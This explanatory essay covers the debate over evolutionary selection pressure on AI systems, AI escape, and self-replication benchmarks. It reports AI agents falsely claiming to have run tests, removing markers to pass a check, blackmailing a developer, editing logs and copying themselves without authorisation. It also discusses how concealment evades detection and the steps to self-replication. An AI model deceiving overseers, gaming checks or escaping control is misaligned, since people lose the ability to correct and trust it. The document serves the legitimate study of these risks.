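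### What it takes for a trait to spread

Hendrycks supports his use of Lewontin's conditions with the Price equation, which the American scientist George Price published in 1970. It describes how the average value of a trait changes from one generation to the next, and it applies to anything with descendants, whether or not it has genes:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w Δz) / w̄

Here z is an individual's trait value, w is the number of copies it leaves, and Δz is the average difference between its copies and itself. A bar and E both mean an average over the population. Cov(w, z) is the covariance of w and z, which is positive when individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. In words, the change in the average trait is the effect of selection plus the effect of changes during copying.

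Suppose that 1 per cent of the AI agents in use hide their mistakes from the people who check them. This makes them look more reliable, so at each release round customers order 10 per cent more copies of an evasive agent than of an honest one. Let z be 1 for evasive agents and 0 for honest ones, so that the average of z is the evasive share, p. If every copy is exact, the second term is zero and the equation becomes

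Δp = 0.1 × p(1 − p) / (1 + 0.1p)

The ratio of evasive to honest agents starts at 1 to 99 and grows by a factor of 1.1 each round. The evasive share rises by only about 0.1 percentage points in the first round. It reaches half the population when 1.1^t = 99, after about 48 rounds, and by then it is rising by 2.4 points a round.

Suppose that developers find and discard a fraction d of the evasive copies in each round. The ratio of evasive to honest copies is then multiplied by 1.1 × (1 − d) each round, which is less than 1 if d is more than about 9 per cent. If developers catch 20 per cent, the ratio falls by 12 per cent each round. If they catch 5 per cent, the evasive type still reaches half the population, but takes about 104 rounds.

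Developers could also retrain the evasive copies they find, which makes the second term of the equation negative. If they turn 5 per cent of evasive copies into honest ones each round, the evasive share stops rising at about 45 per cent, because retraining then cancels the evasive copies' advantage in sales.

In this example, evasion spreads unless developers detect enough of it, even though they dislike it throughout. The 10 per cent advantage is an assumption, and the Price equation doesn't show whether it is realistic. The equation is true of any population with descendants, including a herd of dairy cows, so Hendrycks needs separate evidence that selfish systems will sell better or last longer.

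### The domestication reply

In *The Selfish Machine?*, Simon Friederich, a philosopher at the University of Groningen, and Maarten Boudry accept that AI development may satisfy Lewontin's conditions. They object that breeding cocker spaniels also satisfies them and has not produced animals that seek to dominate.

They borrow a framework from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith, who places evolving populations in a "Darwinian space". Its dimensions include how faithfully individuals copy themselves and how much their success depends on their own features rather than luck. Populations near one corner are textbook cases of natural selection, with many small variations and clear lines of descent. Others barely meet the definition or fall just short of it. For example, empires grow at different rates but do not clearly reproduce, and most computer viruses reproduce without varying.

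Boudry and Friederich consider AI development very different from textbook natural selection. Mutations arise whether or not they help, whereas engineers usually have some idea of what a change will do. Engineers can also replace a whole design at once, as aircraft makers do using their knowledge of aerodynamics.

AI companies also copy ideas from competitors and combine parts of different products, especially when developers publish their work. An animal's family tree has separate branches because the animal inherits its traits from only one or two parents, but this mixing tangles the branches between AI systems. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection "loses traction" as that happens.

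Boudry and Friederich give most weight to who does the selecting. Darwin opened *On the Origin of Species* with farmers and pigeon fanciers who chose which animals would breed, and only then turned to nature, where nobody chooses. The formal theory applies equally to both, so Hendrycks sets the difference aside. Boudry and Friederich reply that it makes "all the difference" to which traits spread. They accuse him of using natural selection in a broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that AI systems evolve, and then in a narrow sense, blind selection, to conclude that the systems will become selfish.

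Dog owners have often killed aggressive dogs or prevented them from breeding, so many breeds are now gentle and obedient. The usual test of domestication is whether people control an animal's reproduction. Most house cats fail this test because they choose their own mates. AI systems pass it because people control how new models are made. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by making slightly different copies of itself and competing with other models in the wild. Boudry and Friederich expect developers to weed out models that show signs of selfishness or deceit, but they warn that "domesticated" does not mean "safe". People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could breed AI weapons for lethality while controlling every copy.

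This objection refutes the claim that Lewontin's conditions alone lead to selfishness. The example of the evasive agents still holds, because the people in it control all the copying and want honest systems but can select only on what they notice.

### Aviation and nuclear power

Market competition might still push companies towards dangerous products that none of them wants. Boudry and Friederich answer with two industries that became safer under competition. Airlines compete partly on safety, publish their safety records and investigate accidents thoroughly. Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of costly legal settlements after the 1988 bombing of one of its flights over Lockerbie exposed failures in its security. Nuclear power has become one of the safest sources of energy, measured by deaths per unit of energy and counting its accidents, although some critics expected companies to cut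 corners in a rush to build cheap reactors.

Boudry and Friederich admit that AI differs from both nuclear reactors and aircraft. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on a few well-understood failures, such as a loss of coolant, but a general-purpose AI can fail or be misused in far more ways. Engineers also understand reactors and aircraft much better than they understand deep learning. Boudry and Friederich reply that breeders worked for thousands of years without knowing about DNA. Some of the breeders' experiments went wrong and produced poisonous potatoes, but their ignorance of genetics did not make crops selfish.

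Aviation and nuclear power support a narrower conclusion than the one Boudry and Friederich draw. A plane crash is public, investigators can usually work out its cause, and passengers have an obvious interest in avoiding the next one. If an AI agent conceals its errors, its customer stays satisfied, and the harm may fall on somebody else. Aviation and nuclear power also had strict regulators. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that competition leads to safety only where consumer preferences, regulation and liability push that way. For AI, those pressures depend on people being able to tell which systems are unsafe.

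### Selecting for the ability that erodes control

In April 2026, the evolutionary biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels took up the argument in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Szathmáry is known for his work on the major transitions in the history of life, and Steels founded the AI laboratory at the Free University of Brussels (VUB). *Evolvable AI* distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which they don't. These correspond closely to Boudry and Friederich's domesticated and feral AI, and both groups consider the uncontrolled kind worse. Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* reports that the biologists think catastrophe less likely if people keep a breeder's control.

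They doubt that people can keep control over AI reproduction. HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an announcement from Szathmáry's institute, explains why. Farmers selected animals for traits that had no effect on human control over their breeding, such as milk yield in cows. But AI developers select for cognitive ability, which may also help a system deceive people and escape their control.

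Breeders did select for tameness, as Boudry and Friederich's example of dogs shows, so the objection that domestication ignored controllability is too strong. A better objection is that tameness did not conflict with milk yield, whereas usefulness and controllability may conflict in an AI. A company that wants an agent to find flaws in software will prefer one that is good at it, and the same skill could let the agent escape the container in which the company tests it. Chess engines, Boudry's example, avoid this conflict only because skill at chess does not help a program escape.

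The biologists also see advantages in the features that make AI development less Darwinian. Open Forum compares sharing code to bacteria picking up antibiotic resistance genes from other lineages instead of waiting for the right mutation. Directed changes could also speed up evolution. The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research notes that an AI could pass on what it had learned and improve by design. AI could therefore change very quickly even if Boudry and Friederich are right that it is a marginal case of natural selection.

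### What testing can miss

Boudry condensed his criticisms into a commentary for the same journal, and the biologists replied in July. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can go wrong even when people control all of it. Testers have to judge a complex AI by its outward behaviour, which biologists call its phenotype, so rare but catastrophic failures are hard to find.

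Suppose a model does something disastrous once in every 100,000 tasks on average. A developer who tests it on 10,000 tasks has about a 90 per cent chance of seeing nothing wrong. If customers then give the model 10 million tasks a day, it will do something disastrous about a hundred times a day, even though it has not evolved or deceived anyone.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry concedes that judging AIs from the outside carries some risk, but again answers that breeders have nearly always worked this way. The precedent is less reassuring for AI because a capable AI, unlike a dog, might work out what its testers are looking for and act that way to pass the test.

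Boudry and Friederich consider whether an AI might hide its selfishness and find the argument close to circular. An AI would do this only if it were already selfish, and selection was supposed to explain how it became selfish. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument would need many generations, each a little more selfish than the last, without the designers noticing and responding.

The argument need not be circular, because selfishness can begin without selection. Flawed training might produce some evasive models by accident, and which kinds survive would then depend on testing. Suppose two kinds each have the 10 per cent sales advantage from the earlier example, and developers detect 20 per cent of one and 2 per cent of the other in each round. After 20 rounds, the easily detected kind has shrunk to about 8 per cent of its original size relative to honest models, while the other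 has grown to about four and a half times its original size. Testing has therefore selected for concealment without any model having to plan it. This requires evasion to pass from one version to the next, which developers could prevent by finding and removing its cause.

### Many breeders and bad breeders

Boudry and Friederich's comparison also seems to assume that somebody is in charge of selection. Müller and colleagues argue that selection among open-weight models "looks less like husbandry and more like ecology". Developers publish the weights of these models, so anyone can copy and modify them, and users, hobbyists and competitors all influence which versions spread.

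Boudry replies that most domestication had no central direction. Thousands of medieval farmers produced their own crop varieties, often without meaning to, and dog owners bred terriers and sheepdogs for different purposes. He thinks this variety of aims makes it less likely that AIs will all evolve in the same direction, such as towards selfishness.

He is right that having many breeders does not make selection blind. But different aims can still favour the same trait. A system that is awkward to switch off may last longer whether it runs a shop or a newspaper, and a system that looks reliable will attract most kinds of customer. Variety among breeders also does more to keep the average system safe than to prevent dangerous exceptions. If 999 out of a thousand groups modify a model responsibly, the remaining version may still be dangerous if it can spread.

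Some people who breed AIs will have bad aims. Müller and colleagues note that even if AI companies select for docility, platforms may later select for engagement and criminals for skill at attacking computers. Boudry accepts this but attributes the harm to human purposes. He compares such systems to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. Calling the AIs selfish would add nothing to the explanation, just as saying that poodle genes manipulate people into liking fluffy dogs adds little.

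This is a good reason to hold companies and criminals responsible, but it offers little reassurance about the outcome. Tobacco companies did not need to want their customers dead to sell a product that killed them. Selection for profit can likewise produce a harmful AI that nobody set out to make, and this is the strongest part of Hendrycks's argument.

Boudry thinks the strongest commercial pressure instead favours helpful and obedient AIs, which companies, regulators and customers all want. He cites the writer Will Rinehart's observation that newer models do better on tests of alignment (how well a system's behaviour matches what people intend). This is evidence that developers can select for good behaviour. But the tests measure only what their designers know how to look for, and Boudry himself says the same pressures have made models sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they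 want to hear.

### Deception or role-play?

Müller and colleagues argue that deception could lead from controlled breeding to uncontrolled reproduction. An AI that deceives people gains leverage over them and could use it to expand its abilities, including the ability to make varied copies of itself. They cite a March 2026 report in *IEEE Spectrum* about an AI agent that blackmailed a developer.

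Boudry denies that language models really deceive anyone. In biology, he writes, a deceiver sends false information that helps it survive or reproduce. A moth with deceptive wing markings doesn't know it is fooling a bird, but the genes for those markings become more common because the bird is fooled. Once a company has released a language model, the model's further spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. In his view, it only appears to deceive, because it has learned from text by people who lie. Boudry also cites Séb Krier, an AI policy researcher at Google, who observes that a model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write like a rogue AI, just as it will declare undying love in a romance.

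Role-play plausibly explains the tests in which small changes of wording remove the bad behaviour. It explains the attack on Hugging Face less well, because the agents there edited their logs. The edited logs would have misled anyone who relied on them, whatever was happening inside the agents. So although Boudry may be right that the agents had no wish to survive, "the appearance of deception" is a poor description of what they did.

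Boudry says that for an evolutionary account to hold, deceptive agents would have to outcompete honest ones over many generations, and their deceptiveness would have to be inherited and help them reproduce. He argues that deceptiveness currently hinders reproduction, because companies retrain models that deceive. Neither the blackmail report nor the Hugging Face attack meets his standard, because neither involved successive generations of agents.

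But companies can retrain a model only for deception they have found, and Boudry's argument about a released model leaves out what happens during training. Hendrycks points out that when people reward a model for telling the truth, they are rewarding it for saying what they believe to be true. If a false answer convinces them, training makes similar answers more likely, and later versions may inherit the tendency. Success at misleading people then affects the next model, which is a limited form of the feedback that Boudry says is missing. Sycophancy, a mild example, requires no desire to survive and can develop while people control every copy.

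### Who sets the test for the Darwin Gödel Machine?

The Darwin Gödel Machine, a program that rewrites its own code, is a practical test of the two positions. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber had earlier imagined a "Gödel machine" that would change its code only after proving mathematically that the change would improve it. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that such proofs are impractical, so the Japanese company and Jeff Clune's laboratory at the University of British Columbia replaced them with trial and error.

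The program keeps an archive of coding agents. It picks one as a parent, has a language model write a modified version, and tests the offspring on programming problems. Agents that do well can become parents too. This process meets all of Lewontin's conditions because the agents differ, offspring inherit most of their parent's code, and agents with better scores have more descendants. Since the agents are made of code and modify code, they can also become better at making modifications.

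Müller and colleagues see this kind of research as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry objects that people wrote the tests. The main tests are SWE-bench, in which agents fix software bugs, and Polyglot, a set of coding challenges. An agent's success on these tests largely determines whether it reproduces, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. By the criterion both sides accept, Boudry is right to call this controlled breeding.

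People who set the selection criterion can still end up selecting for behavior they did not intend. Sakana AI reports that some agents falsely claimed to have run software tests. When the researchers added a check for such claims, one agent scored well by removing the markers the check relied on. The researchers noticed because they kept a record of every change.

More recent work gives the program a larger part in setting the selection rule. University of Cambridge's *The Red Queen hypothesis* (2026) describes a Red Queen Gödel Machine, in which the agents and the evaluators that judge them evolve together. The name comes from the biological idea that a species must keep evolving just to keep up with its rivals. The researchers call the work preliminary. People still run the experiment, but it is harder to predict what the system will select for when the evaluators also change.

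The distinction between breeding and an ecosystem is hard to apply because a project could move from one towards the other in small steps. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, argue that regulators will struggle to use the distinction until somebody turns it into measurable thresholds. They propose assessing whether the agents and software around a model can evolve, as well as what the model itself can do. By that measure, the Darwin Gödel Machine would already score highly for heredity and variation, but it would still depend on people for computers to run on and permission to continue.

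## Selection once reproduction escapes human control

The agents in the Darwin Gödel Machine leave descendants if they do well on tests that people wrote. If some of them could copy themselves onto computers outside the experiment, their reproduction would no longer depend on their test scores. An agent that was bad at fixing software but good at getting onto new machines would leave more descendants than one that was excellent at fixing software but stayed where it was. In Open Forum's account of the ecosystem scenario, an AI succeeds by persisting and spreading.

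Hendrycks defines this kind of success physically, as using more free energy or carrying information that occupies more space for longer. He likens dangerous agents to an invasive species, but notes that pursuing power to an extreme can reduce an agent's fitness. A program that quietly copies itself onto badly maintained computers might outlast one that tries to take over a data centre and attracts attention.

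Natural selection favours whatever leaves the most copies, even if it does not live long. Pacific salmon, for example, die soon after they spawn. An AI lineage could likewise consist of short-lived copies that never resist deletion, provided that each makes enough new ones first, and a test for resistance to shutdown would miss it. Boudry and Friederich quote Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, who was therefore not quite right to say that if people program AIs wrongly, natural selection will favour those that "prioritize their own survival above all else".

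### Parasites in Tierra

Researchers have watched this kind of selection in software. Around 1990, the ecologist Tom Ray built Tierra, a simulated computer inside a real one, and put in it an 80-instruction program that only copied itself. The copies competed for memory and processor time. Tierra introduced random errors and, when memory filled up, mostly deleted the oldest programs. Ray did not score the programs or choose which ones to keep.

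Parasites soon evolved. One had only 45 instructions because it had lost its copying code and ran a neighbour's instead. It was shorter, so it took less time to copy. Hosts then evolved resistance, and hyperparasites evolved that exploited the parasites, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution*. Cooperative programs also appeared, and cheats invaded them. The parasites could not take over completely, because they had no copying code to use when hosts became rare.

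Selection in Tierra sometimes favored less capable programs, such as the parasite, which succeeded by losing an ability. An escaped AI lineage might also lose abilities that people value if smaller copies spread faster.

Avida, a later system, gave each program its own protected memory and rewarded it for performing logical operations. Its programs also came into conflict, and when researchers let hosts and parasites evolve together, more complex functions evolved repeatedly. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry conclude in *Evolvable AI* that selfish replication "reliably" leads to cheating, parasitism, deception and manipulation, even in very simple systems.

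Tierra is good evidence that such behaviour can arise when nobody intends it, but much weaker evidence about what would happen on the open internet. Ray designed Tierra's instructions so that a program could often survive a random change, whereas such a change usually breaks ordinary software. He also gave every program a share of processor time, while computers on the internet have owners who want to use them for something else. A Tierra program of 80 instructions takes almost no time to copy, but the weights of a large AI model can fill hundreds of gigabytes.

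Other differences make the internet more dangerous. Tierra's programs could steal only memory and processor time, while programs on the internet could also steal passwords and money and deceive people. An AI agent can also write working code on purpose instead of waiting for a random error to produce it. Tierra can therefore help us understand what selection might produce, but not how likely a lineage is to get started.

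Ray's programs also could not run outside their simulated computer. The NESS's *Evolving AI* (2026) supports keeping evolving AI in a similarly isolated "sandbox" but doubts that this will be enough, because a deceptive system might persuade its users that it was safe to release. The agents that attacked Hugging Face got out without having to persuade anyone to release them.

### Harm without superior intelligence

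The HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research uses rabies to explain why evolvable AI could become dangerous well before it matches human intelligence. The rabies virus has five genes and no brain, but it can change how a dog behaves. It travels along the nerves to the brain, often makes the dog aggressive, and gets into the dog's saliva, so a bite passes it on. Viruses that happened to affect their hosts this way infected more animals, so selection favored them even though they had no understanding of their hosts.

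Software could exploit human weaknesses in a similar way. The Brighter Side of News reports that Müller and his co-authors mention the human appetite for sugar and say that current language models can exploit people's desire for affection and attention. If users kept paying to run the chatbots they had grown attached to, chatbots that encouraged attachment would spread. A new AI lineage would lack rabies's long history of selection inside mammals, but a language model starts with a great deal of information about what influences people, because it has learned from their writing.

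On a related point, *Robot Evolution* argues that evolving robots with the intelligence of an animal could do significant harm, particularly if they cooperated in large numbers, as ants and wasps do.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* argues that computers cannot replace humans unless they can replicate entirely without human help and keep getting better at it. That may be right about replacing humanity, but it is too strict as a condition for harm, since the rabies virus kills people even though it cannot replicate without a host.

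Müller and his co-authors also expect harm from competition for resources, arguing that an efficient self-replicating system will "sooner or later" divert something that people need to survive. Exponential growth makes this more plausible. If a lineage used one millionth of the world's computing power and doubled every month, it would still use less than 1 per cent after 13 months, but after 20 months it would need all of it. However, predators, disease, shortages or pest control usually stop populations from doubling before they exhaust their resources, so their prediction depends on nothing else stopping the AI lineage first.

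Competition also requires both sides to need the same resources. In *Pan-Evo*, Sherwin (2024) suggests that AI might do little harm to living things if humans and AI both behave intelligently, because very different environments suit them best. Machines don't need farmland to grow food, for example, and people can't live in a vacuum. But an AI lineage would begin by using the same computers and electricity grids as people. Sherwin's suggestion also wouldn't apply to a lineage that spread without intelligence, as rabies does.

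### Why partial control selects for escape

Antibiotics kill susceptible bacteria and leave resistant ones to multiply. Müller and his co-authors expect attempts to control evolving AI to have the same effect. They argue that imperfect control will select most strongly for whatever helps a system escape it.

Suppose a lineage has a million copies on the internet, and 100 of them carry an inherited change that helps them hide from security software. Each sweep by defenders removes 99.9 per cent of the ordinary copies and half of the resistant ones.

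| | Ordinary copies | Resistant copies | Resistant share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 999,900 | 100 | 0.01% |
| After one sweep | about 1,000 | 50 | about 5% |
| After two sweeps | about 1 | 25 | about 96% |

Two sweeps have made almost the whole population resistant, but only about 26 copies remain. If they can't multiply, about five more sweeps will probably remove them all.

Now suppose that each surviving copy becomes ten before the next sweep. Half of the resistant copies survive each sweep, so their number grows fivefold each round, while the number of ordinary copies falls to a hundredth of what it was. The whole population shrinks to about 2,600 after two rounds but exceeds 1.5 million after six, when nearly every copy is resistant.

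In this example, resistant copies therefore increase over time if they more than double between sweeps. If they double once a day, sweeping twice a day will eliminate them, but sweeping once a week will not. Imperfect control always raises the resistant share here, but it can still eliminate the lineage.

Resistance also has to exist before selection can favour it. If all million copies were equally vulnerable and none changed, three sweeps would probably eliminate them. If one copy in 10,000 could evade each of two unrelated defences, only one in 100 million could evade both, and a population of a million would probably contain none. Doctors treat tuberculosis with several drugs at once for a similar reason. This protection fails if a single ability defeats both defences, as skill at understanding computer systems might.

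Boudry's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) notes that people have eradicated only one human infectious disease, smallpox, after centuries of effort. Smallpox had no animal host, and its victims were easy to recognise. But an AI lineage could survive unnoticed on forgotten computers, and its copies might look like ordinary software.

### How fast digital evolution could be

Inherited learning, borrowed components and deliberate redesign could make digital evolution faster than biological evolution. Open Forum explains that a language model might predict which function it needed to survive, then find code that provided it. The Brighter Side of News compares this with cancer, which uses developmental programs already present in the body's genome.

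Lo and Zhao (2026), in *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, built a mathematical model of how much difference this could make. In each generation the environment is in one of two states, and each member of a population chooses one of two actions. Only those whose action suits the state have offspring. Everyone faces the same state, so a lineage whose members all bet on the likelier one would die out the first time the other occurred. If the first state has probability p, a lineage grows fastest when a fraction p of its members choose the first action. When a fraction f choose it instead, the lineage loses long-run growth in each generation equal to

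R = p log(p / f) + (1 − p) log((1 − p) / (1 − f))

Lo and Zhao call this loss "growth regret". It is zero when f equals p.

Lo and Zhao then change the environment so that p rises from 0.4 to 0.6. One individual in 10,000 already behaves in the way that suits the new conditions, and the rest behave in the old way. They compare how many generations three kinds of evolution need, on average, to reduce the population's regret to 1 per cent of its initial value.

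| Kind of evolution | How the population adapts | Generations |
|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | The better-adapted lineage outgrows the other | about 145 |
| Lamarckian | The other lineage also learns, closing 10% of the gap each generation, and its offspring inherit the improvement | about 22 |
| Agent-directed | Before learning, it tries out a variant that closes a random part of the gap, up to half | about 6.2 |

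Darwinian evolution is slow here mainly because the better-adapted lineage starts out so rare. It grows about 8 per cent faster per generation than the other lineage, and at that rate takes roughly 114 generations to become common. With inherited learning, the other lineage can itself improve, so adaptation doesn't depend on a rare competitor replacing it. Its gap shrinks to about a tenth of its original size in 22 generations, and regret, which varies roughly with the square of the gap, falls to about a hundredth.

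Lo and Zhao chose these numbers for illustration, not from measurements of AI systems. Inherited learning beats natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 7.8 per cent of the gap per generation, so their 10 per cent is barely enough. They also leave out mutation and give the agent-directed lineage an evaluator that always recognises the best variant. An escaped AI would have no such evaluator for methods of avoiding detection, and a failed experiment might lead defenders to it.

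Trying ten variants per generation only reduces the average from 6.2 generations to 3.9. The NESS describes an AI testing billions of possibilities in moments, but every trial of a large model takes computing time, which an escaped system would have to steal or buy. Changing its prompts or the code around it would take much less computing time than retraining it, so digital evolution could be fast in traits that depend on prompts or code and slow in those that require retraining.

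Lo and Zhao also consider an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent then keeps improving at the wrong thing, and trying more variants only speeds this up. Natural selection eventually corrects the population, because the lineage that suits the environment grows faster. Lo and Zhao present this as a warning to developers whose tests miss what they care about.

The same result would apply to escaped systems, with the goals their developers gave them as the "wrong" target. Selection would favour spreading, so systems that spread better would gradually replace those that kept their old goals. This could take a long time if the old goals did little to slow copying. If the target in Lo and Zhao's example were 0.55 instead of 0.6, the better-adapted lineage would have an advantage of only about 0.5 per cent per generation and would need roughly 1,800 generations to become common. Docile systems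 might stay docile for a while after escaping, much as feral dogs keep many traits of their tame ancestors.

### Computer viruses, parasites and defenders

Boudry agrees that escaped AIs would probably be very hard to eradicate, but he expects a long arms race rather than the end of the world. His closest precedent is the computer virus. A hacker who designs a new virus has an advantage until defenders recognise it, and some viruses alter their own code to avoid recognition. But defenders catch up long before a virus reaches every computer, and several decades of this contest have led to no truly catastrophic outcome.

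This record is good evidence that self-copying software has trouble keeping control of other people's computers, but it is weaker evidence about evolution. Boudry and Friederich point out that most computer viruses reproduce without varying. Viruses that alter their own code mostly change how it looks to a scanner, not what it does, and improvements in malware usually come from people. Defenders have therefore had a lot of practice against human programmers, but hardly any against software that improves by itself.

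In his later essay, Boudry adds that parasites almost never kill off their host populations and that viruses often become less lethal. The myxoma virus, for example, which the Australian government released in 1950 to control rabbits, at first killed more than 99 per cent of the rabbits it infected. Milder strains soon displaced the original because rabbits infected with them lived longer and spread the virus to more rabbits, but the first outbreaks had already killed a very large number.

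Parasites also do not always spare their hosts. A fungal disease that people spread by trading live animals has helped drive dozens of amphibian species to extinction. The fungus can destroy a vulnerable species because it survives on hardier ones.

The comparison with parasites is reassuring only if people are the host. An AI lineage would live on computers, so it would depend on people only while they supplied its electricity and hardware. If machines could do that work, Boudry's argument would imply that the lineage benefits from preserving the data centres but not the staff.

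Boudry's third reason for confidence is that defenders will have AI too. He expects docile, well-aligned systems to hunt down the feral ones. In the earlier example, if better defences removed 90 per cent of the resistant copies in each sweep instead of half, the survivors would have to multiply more than tenfold between sweeps for their numbers to keep growing. Defenders would also have the help of computer owners and, at least at first, far more computing power. But they would need to trust their own AIs, which might share weaknesses with the escaped ones if both came from the same model.

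Boudry thinks feral AI could become an existential risk only if one system improved so quickly that it won permanently before anyone could respond. Lo and Zhao's model gives some reason to think that digital arms races could move faster than biological ones, but it does not show that escaped systems would win, because defenders can also learn and redesign their own systems.

An arms race can do enormous harm even if neither side wins. Boudry compares the contest between humans and escaped AIs to the one between antibiotics and bacteria, but resistant bacteria kill more than a million people a year. He gives good reasons to doubt that escaped AIs would exterminate humanity, but his case that people could live with them comfortably is weaker.

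### The dispute over a "Wuhan moment"

*Evolvable AI*, by Müller and co-authors, asked whether the world was approaching "a kind of Wuhan moment with worldwide repercussions". Boudry thought the comparison overblown. The virus that caused COVID-19 came from a lineage that had evolved in bats and other animals for a very long time, under constant selection for its ability to spread. Even if it escaped from a laboratory, he wrote, it was only a few mutations away from a virus that had already spread successfully in the wild. AI systems, by contrast, have always been under human control.

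In their July reply, Müller and colleagues said that Boudry had misinterpreted them. They agreed that the coronavirus had evolved in an ecosystem scenario and that AI might be only at the first steps, but said their comparison was about prevention. They argued that scientists had known all the conceivable routes to new animal-borne diseases before the pandemic, and that stricter regulation could have constrained those routes.

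Boudry disagreed. He answered that a ban on markets that sell exotic animals would have been sensible but would only have reduced the risk. He doubted that most virologists would claim to have known every route to a pandemic, since many had expected influenza to cause the next one and nobody could have predicted the particular mutations. He thinks it will be just as hard to predict which feral AIs might cause trouble.

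Boudry is probably right that "all conceivable routes" is an exaggeration. But regulators can restrict the trade in wild animals without predicting a particular mutation. Similarly, if nobody can tell in advance which AIs will be dangerous in the wild, that is a reason to limit self-copying in general, which Boudry also supports.

The virus's long history is a real difference, but a smaller one than he suggests. Wild selection gave the coronavirus its ability to infect cells, whereas an AI might get its ability to break into computers from developers who trained it to find security flaws. It could then escape with the skills it needed, and evolution in the wild would only have to improve them.

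In their reply, Müller and colleagues concentrated on how soon the danger might arrive and did not answer Boudry's arguments about computer viruses and parasites. They cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves. They accepted that this was "not yet a consequence of evolution" but argued that it could open the way to the ecosystem scenario. They also warned against confident statements about timing, because developers disclose little and AI progress can accelerate itself. They found it alarming that their intuition matched Hendrycks's.

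Boudry replied that judging whether a machine has goals or interests requires knowledge of psychology and biology as well as machine learning. This is a fair criticism of many predictions of superintelligence, but an odd one of Müller and Szathmáry, who are evolutionary biologists. A shared intuition is still only weak evidence, particularly since *Evolvable AI* drew on Hendrycks's work.

### What both sides accept

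Both sides think AI systems that reproduce and evolve in the wild would be dangerous and very hard to eradicate. Boudry would probably ban self-replicating agents outright, and he thinks some will eventually escape, through an accident or deliberate release. Müller and his colleagues want humans to have complete, centralised control over AI reproduction.

They also agree that this evolution has not yet begun. The Brighter Side of News reports that the biologists see two conditions for a major transition in evolution as unmet, because people still maintain the systems and limits on deployment still prevent open-ended evolution. Boudry thinks current methods are far from removing those limits, while Müller and his co-authors think some are getting close. They disagree more deeply about what would follow an escape. Szathmáry warns that AI could replace humans or at least dominate them, whereas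 Boudry expects something closer to a permanent pest.

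## How far present AI systems can reproduce and persist by themselves

How soon an AI lineage could evolve in the wild depends first on whether AI systems can reproduce there without help. "Reproduction" can mean starting another instance of a model, copying a model to a new machine, or building a successor.

### Instances, copies and successors

An instance is one running copy of a model, and starting another is routine. An agent with a large job can start several more, give each a part of the work and collect the results. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) mentions that the company trains and sells systems that delegate like this. The new agents run on the same weights as the first one and receive the instructions it writes for them. People supply nearly everything else. They own the weights and the servers, pay the bill and decide how many agents may run. If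 they close the account, all the agents stop at once.

Copying a model to a new machine could put it beyond its owner's control. An agent would need the model's weights, a computer with enough specialised chips, software to run the model, and a way to pay for the computer or hide on it. Companies guard the weights of their closed models, but an agent could download an open-weight model. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025 by the UK government's AI Security Institute, put open models only four to eight months behind the best closed ones. People still supply the chips, the electricity and the internet connection.

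A successor is a new model with new weights. Developers choose its design and training data, spend large sums on computing, test the result and decide whether to release it. AI systems now do a growing share of the work between design and release. Unlike an exact copy, a successor can differ greatly from the model that helped build it.

Copying is the most important way for a population of AI systems to grow outside anyone's control. A model's owner limits how many instances of it can be started, and a company trains new models too rarely for successors alone to make a large population.

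### Testing whether a model can copy itself

*RepliBench* uses 86 tasks in 20 families to test four abilities involved in self-replication: obtaining money and computing power, obtaining a model's weights, getting a copy to run on a new computer, and keeping it running for a long time. The researchers who tested five leading models on these tasks concluded that none yet posed a credible threat of self-replication. The models could rent servers from cloud companies and write programs that spread themselves, but they had trouble passing the identity checks that financial services require and setting up agents that would keep running.

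The UK AI Security Institute has tracked scores on 11 of the 20 task families. The best model in early 2023 succeeded less than 5 per cent of the time, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60 per cent. The institute ran these tests in controlled environments, using simulated payment processors and cloud providers where it could. It thought the models were unlikely to succeed in the real world, where a system would have to complete several steps in a row without anybody noticing.

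A model must complete every step to replicate itself, so its overall chance of success can be much lower than its chance at any one step. If it had a 60 per cent chance at each of four steps, it would complete all four about 13 per cent of the time. The institute found that the best models did well at obtaining money and computing power but struggled to get copies running and keep them running. For the same average, such uneven performance lowers the overall chance further. If a model had a 90 per cent chance at each of two easy steps and a 30 per cent chance at each of two hard ones, the average would still be 60 per cent, but it would complete all four only about 7 per cent of the time.

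Even a 7 per cent success rate would be reassuring only if failure made further attempts harder, because a system with 20 independent attempts would succeed at least once about 77 per cent of the time. A model can fail and start again in a test, but on a rented server a clumsy attempt may alert the provider, which can close the account and warn other providers.

The tests are also better at showing that a model is safe than that it is dangerous. The UK AI Security Institute reasons that a model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate on its own, but it doesn't claim that one that can do them all will complete the whole process. This was a good argument for safety when scores were below 5 per cent. It is weaker at 60 per cent, and if models come to pass every task, the tests will no longer show whether they can replicate on their own.

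Müller and colleagues cite two self-copying experiments. In the first, from 2025, AI systems copied themselves without explicit prompting, and in the second, from 2026, they did so without authorisation. Between the two, the UK AI Security Institute said there was no evidence yet of models trying to replicate spontaneously. That may be compatible with the first experiment, since an experimenter can make copying useful without asking for it. Making a copy in an experiment is also easier than keeping a population going. *SOCK* (2025), which proposes another replication benchmark, argues that existing experiments often leave out persistence and give too little weight to practical limits such as the money to pay for computing.

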